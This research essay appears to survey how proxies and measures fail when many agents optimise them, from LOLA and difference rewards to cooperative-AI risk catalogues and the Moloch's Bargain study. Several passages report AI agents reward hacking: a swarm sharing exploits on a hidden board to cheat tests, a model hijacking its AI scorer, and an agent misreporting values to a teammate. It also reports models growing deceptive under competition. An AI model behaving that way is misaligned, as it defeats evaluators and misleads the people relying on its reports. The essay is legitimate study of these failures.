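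These methods make a group better at earning its reward, whether or not the reward is a good one. If the agents can earn more by exploiting a flaw in the reward, better credit assignment will help them find it.

### Learning that takes account of other learners

An agent can also try to influence how its opponent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known method, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two agents' strategies and V₁ for the first agent's expected reward. An ordinary ("naive") learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

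V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

as though the opponent were going to stay the same. A LOLA learner increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because the opponent learns from how the first agent treats it. If the first agent punishes defection, the opponent's next step will be towards cooperation, and a LOLA learner takes this into account.

The researchers tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 points a round, close to constant defection, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA pairs played in line with tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive pairs.

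The Coin Game was a harder test. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is the other agent's colour. If both agents pick up every coin they can, they average zero points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's strategy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly. Agents from different companies would usually have to infer each other's strategies.

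The LOLA experiments only partly support Manheim's prediction that simple agents will generally lose to agents with better models of them. When a LOLA learner played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LOLA learner scored higher, −1.28 against −1.54. But the naive learner also scored higher than the −1.99 it got against another naive learner in the same experiment. The naive learner could lose to a more sophisticated opponent and still benefit from facing it only because one side's gain in the prisoner's dilemma is not necessarily the other's loss.

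LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, so when two LOLA learners meet, each has a false model of the other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA was an attempt to remove this inconsistency, and other successors to LOLA tried to make learning more stable. Researchers in this field were therefore working on failures caused by imperfect models of other agents, the root cause that Manheim identifies. They did not connect these failures with imperfect proxies, because the payoffs in their games were correct by definition.

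### Which individual rewards serve a group?

The strongest evidence against Manheim's charge is *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999). Wolpert and Tumer started from a measure of how well a whole system performs, which they called the world utility. They then looked for individual rewards that would lead self-interested learning agents to produce a high world utility, without anyone having to model the whole system in detail. The uses they had in mind included satellite constellations, data networks and power grids.

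Their central requirement is that an agent must not be able to raise its own reward in a way that lowers the world utility. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* presents a reward that meets it, the "wonderful life utility", which is roughly the change in world utility that would follow if the agent had never existed. Later researchers usually call this kind of reward a difference reward:

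difference reward = group's result with the agent − group's result without it

This works because the agent's actions can't affect the second term, so any action that raises the agent's reward must raise the group's result by the same amount.

Suppose that up to ten agents can use a shared resource, such as a data link. If x agents use it, each gets 12 − x, and an agent that stays out gets 0. The group's total is

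G(x) = x(12 − x)

and each user's difference reward is

G(x) − G(x − 1) = 13 − 2x

| Users | Each user gets | Group total | Difference reward of each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 35 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | −7 |

If each agent's reward is what it gets from the resource, all ten join, because even the tenth gets 2 instead of 0. The total is 20. With difference rewards, the sixth agent gains 1 by joining and a seventh would lose 1, so six join and the total is 36, the highest possible.

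As with the bidders in the earlier contest, whether the first outcome is a proxy failure depends on whose goal we judge it by. If ten owners each want as much as possible for their own agent, the outcome is a conflict of interests rather than a proxy failure. If one owner runs all ten agents and wants a high total, each agent's share is a proxy that fails only when other agents join, and the difference reward corrects it.

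*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011; first published in a journal in 2002) separates mistaken estimates from harmful side effects. In its example of a mistaken estimate, two routers each have one packet to send. They can use a shared link, which costs x³ in total for x packets, or their own private links, which cost 2 each for one packet. A router that estimates its cost as if it were the only user picks the shared link, for an expected cost of 1. If both do this, the total cost is 8, compared with 4 on the private links. Each router's estimate is right for one user and wrong for two, much like the wind map in the earlier example of twenty turbine developers. If each estimate had accounted for the other router's choice, the routers would not both have used the shared link.

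Side effects remain even when the estimates are right. Suppose six drivers travel between two towns by two equally good routes, each with a travel cost of 83. A new road then connects the routes and offers a short cut. Once no driver can do better by changing route alone, each has a travel cost of 92. This is called Braess's paradox. Better information would not prevent it, because every driver already knows the costs. In simulated data networks, Wolpert and Tumer found that sending each packet along its own lowest-cost path could result in a cost per packet up to 32% higher than routing based on the rewards they designed, even though the lowest-cost-path routers had better information.

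Difference rewards still require an estimate of what would have happened without the agent, which nobody observes. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the usual approach of replacing the agent's action with a default one and recalculating the result, and notes that the choice of default can cause difficulties. In the resource example the natural default is to stay out, but a car already on a motorway has no obvious default. COMA avoids choosing one by averaging over possible actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats COMA as a way to calculate difference rewards from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

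A more serious limit is that the designer must control the rewards of all the agents, as Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge when they contrast their systems with human economies. The agents Manheim describes, however, belong to different designers who may not know about one another.

The designer must also already know the group objective. Suppose that each user of the resource causes 6 units of pollution damage that G leaves out. The true value is then

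x(12 − x) − 6x = x(6 − x)

which is highest, at 9, with three users. Difference rewards based on G still bring in six users, and the true value is 0. That is better than the −40 that results when all ten join, but the agents are now working together perfectly towards the wrong total. Karwowski and colleagues did distinguish a proxy reward from the true one, but for one agent at a time. So one line of research had the group without the flawed proxy, and the other had the flawed proxy without the group.

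### When the people being measured react

Learning theorists came closer to combining the two by studying people who change their behaviour in response to a prediction. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues, models this as a game. A decision-maker publishes a rule for classifying people, who may then spend money or effort to change the features it uses. The decision-maker wants the rule to classify people correctly according to their original features.

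Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 70. A loan is worth 10 to an applicant, and each extra point on the score costs 1 to fake. If the bank sets the bar at 70, anyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it without spending more than the loan is worth. If the bank sets the bar at 80, only those with a true score of 70 or more can do so, and the bank gets the borrowers it wants. But a qualified applicant with a true score of 75 now has to pay to fake 5 points. Hardt and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule when the costs of changing features have a certain simple structure. For costs in general, even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable.

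A student can raise an exam score by studying as well as by cheating. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyse when an evaluator who sees only the scores can encourage the right kind of effort. Their main result is that whenever some scoring rule that never penalises higher scores can do this, a weighted sum of the scores can too. No such rule works if cheating raises every score more per unit of effort than studying does.

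Both papers separate the measure from the goal, which the game-playing research did not. Manheim briefly cites Kleinberg and Raghavan as a possible way to study many different agents at once. But in the basic versions of both models, each person responds only to the evaluator, so the problem would be the same with a single applicant. Manheim and Garrabrant had already described this relationship between an agent and a regulator.

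Several predictors can interact through the people they make predictions about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a model whose predictions change the data it will see next. For example, a forecast of default can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper shows that repeated retraining converges if the population reacts weakly enough to the model. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to several predictors that affect one another's data and gives conditions under which they converge together. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that predictors of the same outcome can become unstable, and even chaotic, if they update too aggressively.

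A simple example shows how adding a predictor can cause this. Each navigation app forecasts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast delay is long. The real delay is 35 minutes, minus 0.75 minutes for every minute of delay that each app forecasts. Every week, each app uses the previous week's delay as its forecast.

| Forecast in minutes | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
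|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One app | 24 | 17 | 22.3 | 18.3 | 21.3 |
| Two apps, each | 16 | 11 | 18.5 | 7.3 | 24.1 |

With one app, the forecast approaches 20, where it is correct. With two apps, a forecast of 14 from both would be correct, but their forecasts start 2 minutes away from that and swing further from it every week. Last week's delay is a usable proxy for next week's when one app relies on it, but a bad one when two do. If each app moved its forecast only halfway towards last week's delay, both would settle at 14. This example passes both tests for an interaction-driven proxy failure, although nobody in it is hostile or selfish.

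Competition can also reverse the effect of a better model. Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and colleagues proved in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) that when companies compete for users, better data representations can reduce overall accuracy for users. Suppose three companies each give a single answer, "yes" or "no", for the same 100 users. Users choose a company that is right about them if there is one, and otherwise choose at random. At first, "yes" is right for 60 users and "no" for 40. Two companies answer "yes" and get 30 users each, while the third answers "no" and gets 40. No company would gain by changing its answer, and all 100 users get a right answer.

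Now suppose that better data lets every company make a prediction that is right for 70 users. A company would get about 33 users by making the same prediction as the others, but only 30 by making the opposite one. All three make the same prediction, so 30 users cannot get a right answer from any company. Under a monopoly, the same improvement would have raised the number of right answers from 60 to 70.

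The companies want customers and count them correctly, so they have not failed in Manheim's sense. But a regulator who judged the market by the accuracy of each company's model would be using a proxy that works for a monopoly and misleads when there are three competitors. Since Manheim's paper, theorists have studied some failures of this type in papers on performative prediction and on this kind of competition, although mostly for systems that make predictions and not for agents that take long sequences of actions. Because these papers came later, they do not show that the charge was wrong in 2019.

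### Guarding a team's score

Some recent work on language models treats a team's score as a proxy. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents on one small language model. A planner sets sub-goals, an executor acts, and a critic suggests corrections when the executor gets stuck. An automatic search rewrote each agent's instructions and kept the changes that did not lower the team's success rate on validation tasks.

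A search like this can find instructions that raise the score without improving the team, so the researchers took three precautions. They reported results only on tasks the search had never used. They measured how often the planner and critic changed what the executor did, in case the agents were merely agreeing with one another. And they used significance tests instead of just picking the highest average.

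The precautions changed the conclusion. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team had the highest success rate, at 76.9%, compared with 75.4% for a single agent that had been through the same kind of search. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80), and the team used 1.8 times as many language model calls per task. The planner's input changed the executor's action only 14% of the time, and the critic's input changed it 41% of the time.

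Dylan and colleagues report no reward hacking, but their checks could have missed some kinds of it. Testing on new tasks reveals instructions that fit only the old ones, but not a fault in the success check itself. The same check scores the new tasks, so a team that had learned to exploit it would do well on both.

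## What does cooperative AI research cover, and where do proxies drop out?

Cooperative AI research studies how AI systems can help people, other AI systems or groups of both solve cooperation problems. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out an agenda for the field that focuses on the abilities cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making reliable commitments and building shared institutions.

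An agent with all these abilities could still cooperate when it is supposed to compete, or cooperate well in pursuit of the wrong objective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers the first problem and mostly leaves out the second. More than 40 researchers worked on this catalogue of risks, the first technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research in the field.

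### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

The catalogue sorts failures by whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share an objective. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Drivers making way for an ambulance pull over to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian rules. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Even with a more accurate measure of whether the road was clear, neither driver would have known which way the other was about to turn, so this is not a proxy failure.

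Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different objectives. The catalogue defines it as any outcome that could be made better for one agent without making another worse off, which includes the prisoner's dilemma as well as war. Collusion is cooperation between agents that were supposed to compete, as in a market.

Seven risk factors make these failures more likely. Four are fairly simple:

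- Information asymmetries: agents know different things, which makes bargaining harder and deception possible.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- Commitment and trust: agents that can't make believable promises miss out on good deals, while agents that can may also make believable threats.
- Multi-agent security: attackers can use many agents at once, or target the agents that act for other people.

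The other three are selection pressures, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency. They come closest to Manheim's subject, because each describes how a group can change the conditions its members were built for.

### Selection pressures

Selection pressures, such as training and the choices of developers and customers, determine which behaviours survive. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, while developers and customers keep some models and drop others. Hammond and colleagues warn that competition could select for aggression, deception or spite, especially if developers judge agents by their relative performance.

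Suppose an agent can take a deal that earns it 10 and its rival 12, or one that earns it 6 and its rival 3. A developer who keeps the agents with the highest earnings will favour the first deal. One who keeps whichever agent beats its rival will end up with agents that take the second, giving up 4 of their own earnings to reduce their rival's by 9. If that developer wanted high earnings and used rank as a proxy, this is an interaction-driven proxy failure. Rank tracks earnings well until an agent finds a way to reduce what its rival earns.

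Models can also pick up bad habits from human data. For example, people often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and a model that learns from their writing may negotiate badly because it makes the same assumption. Competition can also produce new abilities through the autocurricula described in the previous section. In one experiment that the catalogue cites, agents playing hide and seek learned to use tools, and in another, an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

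The catalogue's main evidence on selection is an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which language models played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. The same selection pressure had different effects on different models, which is a reason not to predict a group's behaviour from its incentives alone. However, the experiment covers three models, now old, in one game.

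### Destabilising dynamics

Game theorists usually look for equilibria, but agents that keep adapting to one another may never reach one. Their interactions can instead create a feedback loop, like the one behind the spiralling book prices on Amazon. The catalogue's example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

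Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Under modest conditions, it reliably finds the best strategy for a single agent, but with several agents whose interests differ, it may cycle through strategies forever.

This can undermine rules that depend on agents settling into stable behavior. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 pays 7 whether it bids 8 or 100, so it has no reason to misstate its value. Hammond and colleagues report that Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) showed that automatic bidding programs may fail to converge on bidding their true values in such auctions. If a seller used the bids as a proxy for those values, the proxy would then fail because of how the bidders adapt to one another.

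Chaos and phase transitions also make groups hard to predict. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until forecasts are useless, and theoretical work suggests that chaos becomes more common as the number of agents rises. In a phase transition, a small change, such as one more agent or a slightly different learning setting, abruptly changes the whole system. Most of this evidence comes from small abstract games. As of 2025, the catalogue's researchers knew of no chaotic dynamics among frontier AI systems.

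### Emergent agency

Emergent agency means capabilities or goals that a group has but no member has alone. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, and an observer can predict the colony's behaviour by treating the mound as its goal. Similarly, a group of narrow AI systems that separately plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound.

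The example of an emergent goal is a hypothetical set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together they gradually shift users' political views. Emergent agency is the only risk factor in the catalogue without a case study.

William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a later, real incident that comes closer. While attacking the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board, shared exploits there and began to call themselves a swarm. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity tests they were taking, so this was reward hacking by a group. Sharing exploits let some agents do things they couldn't have done alone. The evidence for an emergent goal is weaker because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the message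 board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How far does the exclusion of proxies reach?

Hammond and colleagues call Manheim's 2019 paper the report most similar to their own. But they exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and in a footnote they list alignment (making a system act on the values and preferences of the person it serves) among the subjects they do not study.

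Taken literally, this rule excludes the school that drills its pupils for exams but not the twenty turbine developers, whose map fails only because there are twenty of them. However, the three failure modes take the agents' objectives as given, so they leave out any gap between an agent's objective and what its designer meant.

In Manheim's threshold model, ten agents harm their shared goal by each raising its own metric. Someone who classified this failure by the goal would call it miscoordination, but someone who classified it by the metrics would find no failure, because every metric rose and no agent interfered with another. Developers are more likely to make the second judgement, because they can usually check a metric more easily than a goal.

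Three passages in the catalogue nearly address the missing question. The one on credit assignment assumes that the agents' shared result is measured correctly. Anderson goes further and considers how agents might game credit. If developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a team, agents may claim credit for others' work, or hide their methods so that nobody can copy them. This would be an interaction-driven proxy failure, since a lone agent has nobody to take credit from and a perfect measure of contribution would remove the incentive. Anderson predicts this behavior but reports no experiment on it.

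The passage on distributional shift (a change from the conditions a system was trained in) comes closest. It names other agents' actions as a key source of such shifts and cites the work on competing predictors described in the previous section. Its example is a negotiating agent that trains against too narrow a range of opponents and becomes dangerously overconfident. That fits the part of Manheim's definition in which a learned relationship changes. But the passage does not separate shifts caused by the agents' own optimisation from shifts that would have happened anyway, and only the first kind falls under Goodhart's law.

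The discussion of dangerous collective goals mostly concerns models that are safe alone but harmful in combination. The moderation bots do have proxies, since engagement stands in for what the network's owner or users want. But a single bot could also shift its users' views, so part of that failure would remain with only one agent. The catalogue includes a similar example about recommendation systems. One system can create a feedback loop with a user's beliefs, and several can speed it up.

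The clearest proxy failure in the catalogue appears under security. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another model would score them, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when told that the scorer was human. The catalogue's examples therefore include proxies, but none of its failure modes or risk factors concerns whether a measure still tracks its goal.

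The literature on reward hacking has the opposite gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines the "proxy gap" as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where x is the prompt or the state of the environment, y is the model's output, r* is the true objective and r̃ is the proxy reward. Other agents could enter this formula only as part of x, as though they were scenery. The survey does discuss how a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, often settling on shared blind spots. That is an interaction between two parties, but one of them is a regulator and not a second agent. None of the survey's section headings names multi-agent systems.

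### Matching Manheim's modes to the newer categories

| Manheim's mode | Nearest newer categories | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Miscoordination; destabilising dynamics, especially distributional shift | Poor: neither asks whether the metric still tracks the goal |
| Coordination failure | Miscoordination; conflict if the goals differ | Good, unless each agent uses its own share as a proxy for the group's output |
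| Adversarial optimisation | Conflict; selection pressures | Partial: covers exploitation, but not the victim's flawed metric |
| Input spoofing and filtering | Information asymmetries; multi-agent security | Good |
| Goal co-option | Multi-agent security | Good |

The failure modes that fit well are mostly those that Manheim's early reader thought other fields had already covered. Accidental steering, which that reader found unfamiliar, fits worst. Manheim's list, in turn, has no counterpart for collusion, failed commitments or emergent agency.

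### Fifteen experiments on group failures

Later researchers have begun to test such risks in experiments. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a small simulation for each of 15 risks, including price collusion, deference to authority and garbled messages. Each simulation had fixed rules and a failure criterion chosen in advance. The researchers changed one feature of the interaction, such as the incentives or who could talk to whom, and usually ran each version three to ten times.

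The experiment closest to accidental steering has five agents sharing a server with a capacity of 20 units. Each requests between 2 and 8 units per round, and more computing power always improves its work. If the total T exceeds 20, the server gives each agent

request × (20 / T)²

When all five agents request 4, they use the server fully and each gets 4. If one agent raises its request to 8, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets only 2. An agent gets more by requesting the maximum, whatever the others do, so this is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's measure of its own success is accurate, and it becomes a faulty proxy only if one operator owns all five agents and wants the highest total for the group.

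The researchers tried to fix the problem with instructions. They told some agents to put their own work first, some to put staying within capacity first, and some to do both. The second and third instructions reduced the waste, but neither eliminated it, even though the agents received a report on the overload after every round. In another experiment, three agents had to divide up three tasks and were told that the project would fail if any task remained unclaimed. When two of the tasks offered low rewards, all three runs failed.

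Instructions did not always fail, though. Three agents representing different cultures had to plan a festival together, and without a mediator only one of three runs reached the researchers' threshold for agreement. When the researchers told the agent that summarised the discussion to propose compromises as well, all three runs passed the threshold within a few rounds. But that agent also scored the agreement, so it was judging the results of its own mediation.

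Huang and colleagues conclude that designers often need to change the rules as well as the instructions. One of their experiments shows how easily a rule change can improve a measure without improving the result. Three agents, A, B and C, each need a graphics processor for 6 hours and then for another 4, but only 20 cheap hours are available and no agent can afford the expensive hours that follow. The agents queue in order. An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back and may also "guarantee" one other agent, which moves that agent to the front.

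The researchers count a run as a monopolisation failure if some of the agents use up all the cheap hours and another cannot finish. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to help each other and shut B out. When each guarantee cost $80, their alliance broke down early and there were fewer monopolisation failures. Working through the rules gives a different picture:

| Rule | Typical use of the cheap hours | Agents that finish |
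|---|---|---|
| No guarantees | A, B, C (18 hours) | None |
| Free guarantees | A, C, A, C (20 hours) | A and C |
| $80 guarantees | A, C, A (16 hours) | A |

Each agent needs 10 cheap hours, so at most two agents can finish. Two do finish under the alliance, but the fee reduces that to one. The fee does not help B either, because only 4 cheap hours remain and B's first stage takes 6. The failure count fell because some cheap hours were left over, not because more agents got what they needed.

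The experiment that best matches Manheim's spoofing involves two drones exploring a grid. Only the first can see what each square is worth, and the second relies on its reports. Both were told to put the team's score first and their own second. The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values, including some in each of the eight runs. This passes both tests for an interaction-driven proxy failure, since the reports would be a good guide if the first drone gave the values accurately, and the second would not be misled if it could see the true values. In the one run that the paper describes round by round, however, the drones still took the two most valuable squares every time. The false reports did not lower the team's score in that run and only secured the better square for the first drone, which is consistent with its instructions.

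These experiments are good evidence that such failures can happen, but they tell us little about how often they will. The paper reports few runs, and the models it names, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind those in use in late 2026. More capable models may be better at coordinating, or at exploiting one another. In nine of ten runs of a simulated warehouse, Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its assigned role to earn more points, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini never did. None of the 15 experiments varies how closely a score tracks the goal it stands for, which a direct test of Manheim's theory would need to do.

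### What developers and governments now measure

Safety benchmarks have multiplied, but they also tend to treat proxy failures and multi-agent risks separately. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and sorted the risks they test into ten categories, with reward hacking and multi-agent risks in separate ones. A proxy that fails only when several agents act on it belongs in both categories, and a benchmark designed for either one could easily miss it.

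The scores are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and goal misalignment. Agreement between the four rankings of the models was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A good result on one benchmark was therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on the others. None of the four benchmarks tested multi-agent risks.

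Governments have started to ask who could act on such risks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a three-tier framework prepared for the Australian government. In the first tier, one organisation controls all the agents. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Like the Foundation's catalogue, the framework treats single-agent failures as background.

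The tiers are still useful for thinking about proxies because they differ in who can set the agents' rewards. A company that runs every agent can change all their rewards, so it could use the difference rewards described in the previous section. Organisations that share a marketplace would first have to agree on a common objective. On the open internet, nobody can set everyone's rewards. Reid and colleagues also say that their proposed controls depend on filling certain gaps, one of which is multi-agent evaluation.

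AI developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, judged on 26 August 2026 that these cards contained almost no multi-agent evaluation. The exceptions were some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing businesses for profit.

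## What happens when agents compete on a measured score?

Competition can make a tolerable proxy harmful, because an agent that refuses to game the score falls behind agents that game it. Suppose two schools each have ten hours with their pupils. An hour of teaching adds one exam mark and some learning, while an hour of drilling adds two marks and no learning. If the ministry asks every school for at least 10 marks, both can teach for all ten hours and meet the target. If the ministry gives a bonus to the school with the higher score, a school that drills for one hour scores 11 and beats a school that only teaches. The other school can reply with two hours of drilling and score 12. The contest ends when both schools drill for all ten hours and are tied again at 20 marks, but their pupils learn nothing.

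The exam always rewarded drilling, but that incentive did no harm until each school had to beat the other. A school without a rival would win the bonus by teaching, and if the exam measured learning perfectly, the schools would compete by teaching better. The failure requires both an imperfect exam and competition, so it is an interaction-driven proxy failure. Developers create the same kind of selection pressure when they keep whichever agent ranks highest.

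### How poor methods spread without cheating

The schools in this example decide to drill, but a score can go bad even if nobody tries to game it. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete on how much they publish. Each lab has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes. Careful labs report fewer false positives (results that support a false hypothesis) but work more slowly. In the basic version, each time step works like this:

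1. A lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.
2. One new hypothesis in ten is true. The lab supports a true hypothesis with probability W and a false one with probability W / (1 + (1 − W)e).
3. The lab publishes the result if it is positive. Journals reject negative results.
4. One of the older labs closes. One of the most successful founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

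With W at 0.8, these formulas give the following averages for one lab over 100 time steps:

| Effort | Studies started | Papers published | False papers | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 19.9 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 68 | 60 | 88% |

A lab that takes the least possible care publishes almost nine times as much as one with an effort of 75. Careless labs therefore started more new labs, and effort in the simulation fell towards the minimum, although no lab changed its own methods. The careless labs even publish slightly more true findings (8 against 5), because W stays fixed. The harm in this model is that scientists can no longer trust a published result.

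Smaldino and McElreath then let labs try to replicate one another's findings. A failed replication lowered the original lab's score by 100 times what a paper added. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to the minimum, only more slowly. A simpler version of the model shows why. With enough replication, careful labs did better on average, but a few careless labs escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores. When only the top performers reproduce, those labs' methods spread.

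*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the simulation and found a coding error in the original. In one experiment, labs were supposed to evolve their own rates of replication, but the program ignored those rates. In the corrected version, labs did almost nothing but replication for a while, then shifted to careless new studies. Effort still collapsed in the end, as it had in the original.

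The evidence from real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over five decades despite repeated warnings. The model could explain this, but so could other factors, such as the cost of recruiting more participants. They also stress that publication counts are rarely all that matters for a scientist's career. In some fields, the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues may matter enough to offset the pressure to publish.

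### What can stop the decline?

Braganza's model in *Proxyeconomics* adds agents who care about the goal as well as the score. Each agent chooses how hard to work, and its working practices determine how its effort is divided between the two. In the main version, a unit of effort from an agent devoted entirely to the score adds 1 to the score and 0.71 to the goal. For an agent devoted entirely to the goal, the figures are reversed. To score 10, the first agent needs 10 units of effort and the second needs about 14. The burden of effort rises with its square, so the second agent bears twice the burden for the same score.

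In each round, a fixed share of the agents lose, and each loser risks being replaced by a newcomer that copies a winner's practices. If agents care only about winning, practices drift towards serving the score, and tougher competition speeds this up. If agents also get some satisfaction from serving the goal, the drift stops before practices serve only the score. An agent that drifts too far gets so little satisfaction from its work that it stops trying hard enough to compete, even though competing takes it less effort.

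The point where practices settled depended mainly on how well the score matched the goal and how much agents cared about the goal. The intensity of competition had little effect. When agents could also choose their practices instead of just inheriting them, they settled about twice as far from pure score-chasing. Braganza calls the point where practices settle "lock-in", because the agents know they are contributing little to something they value, but competition keeps them from changing course.

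Competition also does some good in this model, because it makes agents work harder and favours talented ones. In the long run, agents served the goal best when about 20% of them lost each round. With much fiercer competition, many agents gave up.

The decline is limited only because the agents' concern for the goal is a constant, which selection cannot reduce. AI developers cannot assume that a model's concern will stay constant, because training it on a score can also change how much weight it gives to honesty or safety.

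### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience, then checked whether the models had become less honest. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful.

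A model wrote competing messages for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people with different personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the message they preferred and explained why. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of them chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the explanations. They then tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content.

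The trained models won up to 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions, although Qwen's sales pitches barely improved. The table shows how often GPT-4o found each problem, with relative changes in brackets:

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
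| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
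| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation means about 32 more false posts in 1,024. The 57.1% rise in misrepresentation means about five more misleading sales pitches. Some of the errors were also small. In one, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

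The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from another. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

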